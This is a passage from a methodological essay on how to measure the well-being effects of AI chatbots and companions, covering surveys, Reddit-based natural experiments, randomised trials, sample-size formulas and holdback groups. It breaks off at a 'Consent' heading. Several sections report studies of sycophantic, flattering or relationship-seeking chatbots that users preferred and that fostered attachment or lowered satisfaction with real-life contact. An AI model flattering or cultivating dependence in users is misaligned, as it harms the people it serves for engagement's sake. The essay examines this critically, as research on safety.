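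De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often don't work even when the file contains everything relevant. They propose using agreement among experts to make up for some of the missing outcomes. That seems reasonable when the experts agree because they are right, but they may also agree because they share a prejudice. Without strong assumptions, an auditor may have to report a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does when the decision-maker saw information that the algorithm did not.

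A lender can get a better estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid if it approves a few of them at random. If it lent to 40 of the 400 applicants it would normally refuse and 34 repaid, it would have six bad loans, but it could estimate that about 340 of the 400 would have repaid, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 280 to 370.

Making decisions at random to learn their outcomes is much harder to justify when the outcome is a crime or a death. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where detaining a defendant hides whether that person would have returned to court. Few judges would release defendants at random to find out.

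The sepsis audits have a similar gap. Wong and colleagues could count a case only if the patient eventually had a culture taken and received antibiotics. If the model didn't flag a patient with sepsis and the staff also missed it, the audit counted the lack of an alert as correct. A hospital could look for such cases by having doctors read the charts of a random sample of patients whom the model never flagged, but they would have to read many charts because most of those patients never had sepsis.

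## Surveys, follow-up studies and natural experiments

Researchers usually have to ask people about loneliness, or about friendships that fade while someone talks to a chatbot, because no hospital or lender records these outcomes. They have done this most often with users of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

### One survey of companion users

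Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where chatbots play roles such as fictional characters, romantic partners and therapists. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Six questions measured well-being, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Seven more measured how intensively people used the chatbots. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages in total.

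The share of people who used Character.AI for companionship depended heavily on the measure. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship, though some of these were probably role-play.

People who gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots had lower well-being than others who used them equally intensively. The gap was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the model's intercept suggests the gap is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The other two measures of companionship were also associated with lower well-being.

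More intensive use, by contrast, was associated with higher well-being in the full sample. Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among intensive users. Their coefficients suggest that this gap widened because other users' well-being was higher with more intensive use, while companionship users' well-being barely changed. Each unit of intensity was associated with 0.30 higher well-being among other users. The figure for companionship users was 0.31 lower, or close to zero, so intensive companionship users felt about as well as light ones. This pattern appeared with only one of the three measures of companionship.

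The researchers acknowledge that their survey cannot rule out the rival explanation that unhappy people look for companions. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and such people tend to be less happy anyway. In a model that included the number of close friends and relatives but left out intensity, the companionship gap was only 0.22. The favorable finding about intensive use is just as doubtful. One of the intensity questions asked whether people were proud to tell others that they used chatbots, and contented people may be more likely to say yes.

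The survey also accepted only people who had used Character.AI for over a month, and half had used it for more than a year. It missed people who left after a bad experience in the first week and people who felt better and no longer needed it.

### The same people a year later

In September 2026 much of the same team published a follow-up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and managed to survey 439 of them again after about a year. Leaving out age, gender and similar controls, their main model has two parts:

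later use = a × earlier use

later well-being = b × later use + c × earlier use + d × earlier well-being

| Link | Estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| a: earlier use to later use | 0.42 |
| b: later use to later well-being | −0.08 |
| c: earlier use to later well-being, directly | −0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| d: earlier well-being to later well-being | 0.75 |

Multiplying a by b gives −0.03. On this model, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start would have well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later because they kept using chatbots intensively.

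Even that small figure may not be an effect of the chatbots, because b links two things people reported in the same survey. If people who became unhappy during the year turned to a chatbot for comfort, that would also make b negative. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing later use with mixtures of earlier and later use. The association stayed negative but weakened as earlier use got more weight, which would also be expected if unhappiness led people to use chatbots.

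The researchers propose that chatbots lower well-being by reducing the time users spend with other people. At the follow-up, more intensive users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these gives about −0.02, or roughly 30% of the total association between chatbot use and well-being. The researchers nevertheless write in the abstract that lower in-person contact "mainly" explains the link, apparently because the remaining association (−0.06) was no longer statistically significant. But that remainder was more than twice as large as the part that went through in-person contact, and among the 331 people still using chatbots it was −0.11 and significant. The researchers asked about time in person only at the follow-up, so they also can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people who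 had lost friends turned to chatbots.

Only 37.1% of participants took the second survey. Most of the others were no longer active on Prolific, so the team could not contact them. Those who returned had been lighter users with lower well-being to begin with, so the drop in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, at least partly reflects who returned.

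To correct for this, the team used Heckman selection. They used each person's first answers and number of completed Prolific tasks to estimate their chance of returning, then added a term based on that chance to the models. In principle, this can account even for unrecorded reasons for dropping out. It works best when the estimate includes something that affects whether people return but is unrelated to their well-being. The number of completed tasks is a reasonable choice, although people who spend all day answering surveys may have less social contact, which could affect their well-being. The method also relies on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can check without data from them, and the researchers accept that some bias may remain.

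Dropout can also remove the most vulnerable people from a study. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 of 149 people a year after an earlier study. Of those who dropped out, 74% had reported a mental health condition at the start, compared with 47% of those who stayed. A year later, people who had said they used AI at least partly for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some of these people may already have had the problem at the start.

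They also found that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did. This may be partly because the scale for problematic use itself counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a sign of a problem.

Knowing the order of events helps, because unhappiness next year cannot cause chatbot use this year. Adjusting for initial well-being also removes much of the difference between people who are usually happy and people who are not. But neither deals with a cause that is already under way at the first survey. Suppose a man's marriage starts to fail in March, he begins talking to a companion chatbot in April, and he reports in a May survey that he is doing fairly well. A year later he is divorced and miserable. His chatbot use came before his misery, but the failing marriage could have caused both. Monthly surveys would give a better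 idea of whether his chatbot use or his mood changed first, though they still might not reveal the trouble in his marriage.

### Who counts as dependent

A survey's questions can also measure the wrong thing, which is a risk with the AI dependence scales that researchers have adapted from addiction research. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, gave items from these scales to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. They also asked participants what AI dependence meant to them and whether they felt dependent.

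Of the 290, 74 said they did. Yet this group's overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their median answer was 2 out of 4 for "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, for being unable to bear losing access.

Their own accounts were more about habit and lost ability than craving. They described asking a chatbot before thinking about a problem, handing over decisions and schoolwork, and losing confidence in their own skills. One wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot". They typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the groups, but Milton and colleagues counted only large differences, so there could be a smaller one. They point out that some US states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. A rule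 like that would miss frequent short use, such as two minutes at a time, forty times a day.

If these young people are right about themselves, the scales have low sensitivity and a survey that uses them will undercount dependence. But people's own judgement is also an imperfect standard. A programmer may say that they depend on a chatbot in the same sense that they depend on a keyboard, and the group who described themselves as dependent also had more positive attitudes to AI. The scale items did correlate with feeling dependent, at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for the items that distinguished the groups, so the scales may rank people more or less correctly but put the cutoff, which strongly affects prevalence estimates, in the wrong place.

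To choose a sensible cutoff, researchers would need to compare questionnaire scores with real-life outcomes, such as failed attempts to cut down, work people can no longer do unaided, or how they cope when randomly assigned to stop using AI. Until someone does this, reported percentages of young people who are dependent on AI mostly reflect the choice of questionnaire.

### Before and after people find a companion

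A natural experiment uses an event that changes some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to how they are doing. Researchers often analyse such events with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

effect = (change among people exposed) − (change among people not exposed)

Suppose the share of people's posts expressing loneliness rises from 4% to 5% after they start using an AI companion, and from 3% to 3.4% over the same period among people who don't use one. The estimated effect is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate relies on the assumption, called parallel trends, that both would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used the companion.

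Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to Reddit, a site where people post under pseudonyms in topic-based forums. They identified users of Replika, a companion app, by phrases such as "my Replika", and compared their posts in the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. The three comparison groups were people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. The team matched 1,984 Replika users to people in these groups with similar activity, vocabulary and signs of distress.

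Replika users' posts showed more loneliness, depression, stress and suicidal thoughts afterwards, relative to all three comparison groups. The difference-in-differences estimates were 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points for loneliness and 0.61 to 1.39 percentage points for suicidal thoughts. The paper also reports the loneliness result as a relative increase of 63% to 106%, which sounds much worse because few posts express loneliness to begin with.

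However, loneliness in the Replika users' posts hardly changed. It rose by 0.03 on the paper's measure of average change, while it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the comparison groups. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that Replika users would otherwise have become less lonely too. The matching may have caused part of the fall in the other groups. To find matches for lonely Replika users, the researchers had to give weight to people whose posts were lonely that year, and some of those people were probably having an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway. This objection applies somewhat less to the result for suicidal thoughts, because they did rise among Replika users.

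Yuan and colleagues report that they checked the parallel-trends assumption. Similar trends beforehand are reassuring, but they can't rule out the effect of an event that happened just as a person started using the chatbot. This is a serious worry with AI companions because people often look for one when their lives change. One of the 18 users the team interviewed had lost a girlfriend and picked a chatbot persona that resembled her. If someone starts using Replika the month after a death, the method counts their grief as an effect of Replika.

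The starting date is also the date of a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may be long after they began using the app. Some people may have first posted because something had gone wrong with the app. The study covers each person's entire Reddit history for the two years, so the second year could include posts in forums where people often discuss loneliness. A person's posts could become lonelier because they had found somewhere to talk about loneliness. The study is therefore reasonable grounds for concern about companions but weak evidence that they cause suicidal thoughts.

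### When a companion changes or disappears

Users choose when to start, but a company usually chooses when to shut down a service or withdraw a model. For an event that affects everyone at once, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They fit the trend before the event, extend it, and measure how far the outcome departs from it:

expected outcome = starting level + trend × day + jump at the event + change in trend × days since the event

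The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the event. If a celebrity's suicide made the news on the day a companion app shut down, the estimated effect of the shutdown would also include the effect of that news.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) catalogued 30 disruptions on 19 platforms. These include the closure of the companion app Soulmate, Replika's removal of erotic role-play, OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. Character.AI announced the ban in October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user had led to legal and regulatory pressure.

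Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough Reddit activity for the team to analyse. They ran classifiers over 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They included trends from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for other news. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. Several reactions were worse when the change removed something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

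Part of this result comes from how Do and colleagues chose the events. Unless users had lost access completely, a change counted as a disruption only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. Finding distress after such events is therefore unsurprising. The study also measured the share of posts that showed distress, not the share of people. After an unpopular change, upset users write more and contented users have little to say, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if the average user feels the same.

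Forum posts are a particularly poor measure of how the Character.AI ban affected teenagers. Many posts come from adults, who kept their access, and the teenagers who lost theirs may stop posting. The company also announced the ban about a month ahead, so some of the distress would fall in the baseline period.

Even if the distress is real, it doesn't show that the companion was good for people, since smokers also feel terrible when they stop. A teenager's well-being might be 7 out of 10 if she had never used a companion, 6 while she uses one, 4 just after she loses it, and 7 again six months later. The companion harmed her compared with never having used it, and the ban harmed her at first compared with keeping it. A study that stopped after 14 days would record only the fall from 6 to 4. If the companion had been helping her, she might have started at 5, risen to 6 while using it, and then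 dropped to 4 in the same way. Only longer follow-up and a comparison with similar teenagers who never used a companion could distinguish the two cases.

The risk of distress is still a good reason to withdraw an AI companion carefully, even one that is bad for people. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning users before ending an interaction with an AI reduced their sense of loss.

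### Linking these events to health and school records

Natural experiments would be much more informative if researchers could link chatbot use to health or school records, with consent or through a trusted body that releases only totals. The linked records would cover people who never post on Reddit or answer surveys. They would also include patients whose doctors never wrote down the word "ChatGPT", whom a search of psychiatric notes would miss.

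Outages are the cleanest of these events because server failures have nothing to do with users' moods, but most are short. Suppose a chatbot's users normally make 40 emergency visits a day for self-harm. Chance alone could easily move that number by 12 on any one day, so researchers would need about 20 days of outages to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change. Even then, they would learn only the effect of briefly losing a chatbot, which could be quite different from the effect of living without one. Similarly, a fall in homework marks during an outage would show that students were relying on the chatbot, but not that they had learned less because of it.

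When a company retires a model, the change lasts, so researchers could use records to check whether its users were better or worse off a year later than users of other models. Distress in the first weeks would matter less by then. The comparison would still require parallel trends, meaning that the two groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount if the model had not been retired, and people who stay loyal to an old model probably differ from those who move on.

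Character.AI's ban offers a better comparison because it has a sharp age limit. It took open-ended chat away from 17-year-olds but not from 18-year-olds, who are otherwise much like them. Turning 18 also changes other things, such as schooling and access to adult health services, so researchers would compare the gap in outcomes between the two ages before and after the ban. Some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot, so the ban's measured effect would be smaller than the effect of having no AI companion at all.

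This comparison would need the company's list of users as well as the health records. Suppose 5% of 17-year-olds used the service, and losing it reduced depression among them by two percentage points. Across all 17-year-olds, depression would fall by only 0.1 points. This is the same size as the rise imagined earlier, which would take around 750,000 people in each group to detect. If researchers could identify the users, a simple comparison would need only a few thousand in each group.

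A staged launch, in which some regions or schools get a system months before others, avoids the problem of withdrawal because it adds the system instead of taking it away. If a school system introduced a tutoring chatbot in half its schools in September and the rest a year later, exams taken without AI could show whether results in the early schools had risen or fallen relative to the others. The order must not depend on how the schools were already doing, which is easiest to ensure by drawing lots. The comparison also ends once the late schools get the chatbot, so a one-year delay could miss a harm that takes three years to appear.

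## Randomised experiments

Random assignment removes the main doubt about surveys and follow-up studies, which is that unhappy people may seek out chatbots. But a trial can only measure the difference between its groups, so its result depends heavily on what the comparison group does.

The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned 981 participants to use ChatGPT every day through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial could test whether voice was worse than text, but it couldn't test whether using ChatGPT was worse than not using it, because all nine groups used it. If ChatGPT had made everyone lonelier by the same amount, the groups would have looked the same.

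*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. The Google DeepMind team had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Only some got a model that used personal information about them. The researchers conclude that repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. But everyone in the trial talked with a model every day, so the effect of repeated use is hard to separate from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row.

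### Warm and flattering chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people is bad for them. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The coldest version was formal and distant, and the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and to emotional or political topics, for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

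At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions also lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more per conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks there was no difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference in social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health is narrow, so a month of these conversations probably had very little average effect on it.

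Yet people became more attached to the warm versions. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more interest in AI companionship in future, by almost as much. At the end of the study, people could also spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Overall, 44% did, but the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones on average.

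Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more but like it less over the month, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows it for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. They call 23 the "number needed to harm", which overstates the evidence, because the pattern is a trend in people's ratings and nobody showed that those people's lives got worse. The comparison was also with a chatbot that the researchers had made colder than normal, and the result was only moderately strong (p = 0.025, one-sided).

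Conversation topic affected emotional health slightly more than the chatbot's personality did. People who discussed their feelings for a month were 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics. To find out whether discussing feelings had harmed people or discussing politics had helped them, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who discussed their feelings were doing about as well as this group, and those who discussed politics were doing better. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

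*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, who either used no AI in the study or had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The conversations were about questionable personal choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where the AI's agreement could do harm.

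People who used the sycophantic version became nearly as willing to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations means the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people.

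The satisfaction result is suggestive, but the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI over people differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The researchers also measured satisfaction in weekly surveys, but they surveyed the group without AI only at the start and end. The finding therefore shows that flattery was worse for satisfaction than neutrality, but not that either chatbot left people less satisfied than having no chatbot would have.

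In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that chose versions by popularity would have launched this one, much as OpenAI launched HH.

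### Giving up ChatGPT, or starting a well-being app

Researchers now struggle to find a large group of people who have never used a chatbot, but they can pay current users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. The study randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

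Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.028). This effect is small, since the average person in that group would be less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. They also reported more contact with people in person and more social support. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT.

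A chatbot that answers every small question plausibly removes some reasons to talk to other people, but the effect could be close to zero. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.19 to −0.01. The team had planned for an effect of at least 0.3. With this much statistical noise, only an estimate of about 0.09 or more in size could have been significant, so if the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate would have been at least almost twice as large.

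Another trial found that a chatbot could help. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the Flourish app or join a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how people feel and suggests activities such as writing a journal or paying someone a compliment. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness and sense of belonging also improved slightly more, but the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

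Two of the six researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The students also knew whether they had the app, and getting something new may have cheered them up. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Still, the result need not conflict with the benefits of giving up ChatGPT, because Flourish is designed to encourage people to turn to their friends, whereas people may have been asking ChatGPT for help instead of a friend.

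### Six months with a different feed

Trials of chatbots rarely last longer than about a month, but a test of social media feeds, which AI systems also rank, ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) persuaded people to install a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. The 9,386 participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative added news from reliable sources, and another promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage.

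Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no significant effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feed with added news reduced hostility the most (0.044) but worsened people's experiences the most (0.068). A platform that measured only one of these outcomes would have missed this trade-off when deciding whether to adopt the feed.

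The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the alternatives might do more if a platform adopted them fully. Stray and colleagues also could not measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed and people started posting differently. Trials that randomise individuals usually miss effects on others. For example, if a man talks to a chatbot every evening and his wife becomes lonely, a trial that surveys only him will not detect this.

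### Problems that random assignment leaves

People who know which group they are in may answer differently because of it. Someone paid $80 to avoid AI for two weeks can guess what the researchers hope to find, and may pay more attention to pleasant conversations with neighbours. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by asking the comparison group to give up AI too, for one day. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the comparison group played word games while the others talked to Replika, so everyone had a daily task. Blinding is easier when everyone gets a chatbot or a feed and only the version differs. Participants in the sycophancy and feed trials did not know which version they had.

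Self-reports can also be wrong about simple facts. Two weeks after the abstention trial ended, the fourteen-day group reported much less AI use than the comparison group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. If people misjudge how much they use a chatbot, they may also misjudge how much their social lives have improved.

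Volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. To join the abstention trial, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night because they have nobody else might well refuse. The trial therefore measured the effect on people who were willing to stop, and the effect on dependent users could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but dropout can make them differ later. In the abstention trial, 85.9% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, who had less money at stake. If the money made the loneliest people in the fourteen-day group more likely to finish, the comparison would understate the benefit of quitting. If unhappy abstainers gave up on both the ban and the surveys, the comparison would overstate the benefit. The researchers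 got similar results after adjusting for dropout, which is reassuring, but the adjustment works only if they recorded the traits that matter. In the feed trial, survey responses fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 3,739 at the end, although the team found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

A trial with many outcomes will often produce a significant result by luck. If a trial has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test. Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance and found effects on three, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time if the outcomes were independent. So the alternative feeds probably changed something, but each of the three results is less certain. The abstention trial had three primary outcomes. A simple correction would lower the threshold for each from 5% to about 1.7%,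 and the loneliness result would miss it. The researchers did not apply a correction because they had predicted a fall in loneliness.

Averages can hide people who got worse, and few trials check for this. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes one that did. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 people to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. About three quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed its advice. The group that discussed problems felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight afterwards, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later.

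The researchers then counted people whose scores for depression or anxiety had worsened substantially or crossed the threshold for a possible disorder. About 6–8% of each group had. People who talked about gardening or football deteriorated as often as those who received advice from ChatGPT, so most of the deterioration was probably ordinary ups and downs. Without a comparison group, an observer might have concluded that the advice made one person in fourteen ill. Even with equal rates, the advice could have made some people ill and kept a similar number well, for the reasons given in the discussion of the fraction harmed.

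The trial was also safer than ordinary use, because Luettgau and colleagues ran every reply through a filter that replaced harmful advice before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Using the filter was right, but it means the trial measured the effect of a chatbot with the worst replies removed.

### How many people a trial needs

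None of these trials could have detected a small rise in a rare and serious event such as a suicide attempt. Suppose that 0.10% of people experience some such event over the course of a trial, and that a new version of a chatbot raises this to 0.11%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

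where an arm is one of the trial's groups, p₁ is the rate with the old version and p₂ the rate with the new one. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives

7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001099) / 0.0001² ≈ 1.65 million

The trial needs about 3.3 million people because the difference between the arms is small compared with the random variation in the number of events. Even with 1.65 million people in each arm, one arm would have about 1,650 events and the other about 1,815.

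| What the trial should detect | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.30 standard deviations | 175 |
| A difference of 0.10 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| A rise from 10% to 11% | 15,000 |
| A rise from 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 |
| A rise from 0.10% to 0.11% | 1.65 million |
| A rise from 0.010% to 0.011% | 16.5 million |

Detecting the same proportional rise in an event that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many people. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per arm to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. This is more than the table gives because they wanted a better chance of detection and corrected for having several outcomes. With 1,000 people per arm, which is large for an academic trial, researchers could reliably detect a rise in the 0.10% event only if the new version made it about ten times as common.

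Even 1.65 million is an optimistic estimate. If half the people offered the new version never use it, the difference between the arms halves and the trial needs about four times as many people. If an event affects 0.10% of people in a year, a one-month trial will have only about a twelfth as many events as a year-long trial.

### Holdback groups

A company with a billion users can enrol three million people in an experiment and control which chatbot they get, which a university cannot do. When the company releases a new version, it can keep a randomly chosen set of users, called a holdback group, on the old one. A holdback group of 1.65 million would be less than 0.2% of a billion users.

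A company could run a randomised experiment in two stages. Before the full launch, it would give the new version to 1.65 million randomly chosen people and compare them with an equal number on the old version. If nothing alarming happened, it would launch to everyone except a small holdback group, which would keep the old version for another six months or a year to reveal slower harms. If the company also measured outcomes for all its other users, it would know their outcome rate almost exactly, so the holdback group would need only about 800,000 people, roughly half as many as each group in the first stage.

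Such a trial would itself harm some people. If the new version causes the rise from 0.10% to 0.11%, about 165 additional people among the 1.65 million who get it will experience the event. If the company instead launched the version to a billion people without a trial, 100,000 additional people would experience the event without anyone knowing that the version was the cause.

A company can easily randomise millions of people, but it still has to learn what happened to them. It could run a classifier over both groups' conversations. False alarms matter less here than in estimates of prevalence, because they occur at about the same rate in both groups and mostly cancel out when the company compares the groups, though they still add noise. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the trial would need about 3.8 million people per arm instead of 1.65 million.

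False alarms cancel out between the two groups only if the new version does not change what people write. People may tell a warmer chatbot about suicidal thoughts that they would have kept from a colder one, which would raise the number of flags without anyone being worse off. A chatbot that upset people enough to make them leave would produce fewer flags. The company should count everyone it assigned to each group, including those who left, and check a random sample of both groups by survey or, with permission, through health records.

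Holdback groups have other limits. People on an old version may switch to a competitor's chatbot, which makes the groups more alike. Keeping an old model running costs money, and the model may have security flaws that the company has to fix. The main limit is that the comparison is between two versions of the product, so a company that replaced its holdback group at every launch could miss a slow decline over ten updates if each update made the product worse by too little to detect. Keeping one group on the same version through several updates would help, as long as those users accepted the older version.

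### Checking early without raising false alarms

A company that sees early signs of harm should not wait a year to act. But if it checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the difference looks statistically significant, it will eventually stop nearly any trial. If the version is harmless, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks at the same level raise that chance to 14%, and a hundred raise it to 37%.

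The usual solution is to set the dates and thresholds in advance and make each check stricter than a single test. The test statistic is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and in a single test it is significant above 1.96. With five checks, the O'Brien-Fleming method requires 4.56 at the first and 3.23 at the second, falling to 2.04 at the last. The Pocock method requires 2.41 every time. Both keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. O'Brien-Fleming is popular because it barely reduces the chance of detecting an effect at the end, but it makes stopping early very hard. For serious harm, Pocock's lower early thresholds may be worth a lower chance of detecting an effect at the end.

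Other methods let the company check as often as it likes. One treats the trial as a series of bets. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the company wants to detect a 10% rise in an event. If the new version causes such a rise, 52.4% of events will occur in its group, and if it is harmless, 50% will. The company starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every event:

- event in the new-version group: multiply the score by 0.524 / 0.5 = 1.048
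- event in the old-version group: multiply the score by 0.476 / 0.5 = 0.952

If the version is harmless, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The company can therefore check the score after every event and stop the first time it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the version raises the rate by 10%, the score takes about 2,640 events on average to reach 20, compared with the 3,465 in the fixed trial, although an unlucky run could take longer. If the version doubles the rate, it takes about 200.

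Both kinds of method can still miss harm to a minority. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial of 2,000 people with one O'Brien-Fleming check halfway through. The treatment strongly harmed 10% of participants and had no effect on the rest. The check stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, because the unaffected 90% diluted the average effect. The paper's alternative uses machine learning to estimate each participant's risk of harm from recorded traits such as age, then gives the people at greatest risk more weight in the test. In a large enough trial, this makes a stop more likely when the treatment harms only some people, but only if the recorded traits distinguish them.

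Adam and colleagues point out that a company can stop a trial for only some of its users. If a new version harms teenagers and helps adults, the company could withdraw it from teenagers and continue the trial with everyone else.

The company should write down, before launch, which outcomes it will monitor, what thresholds apply and what it will do if results cross one. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a new version can always find a reason to wait for more data. In clinical trials, an independent committee often sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue. Thresholds help only with outcomes the company measures, so they would not have stopped HH, which OpenAI launched without testing for sycophancy.

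A company may also reasonably accept more false alarms about a suspected rise in suicides than about a rise in boredom, because mistakenly pausing a launch for two weeks does little harm compared with missing a real rise in suicides.

### Consent

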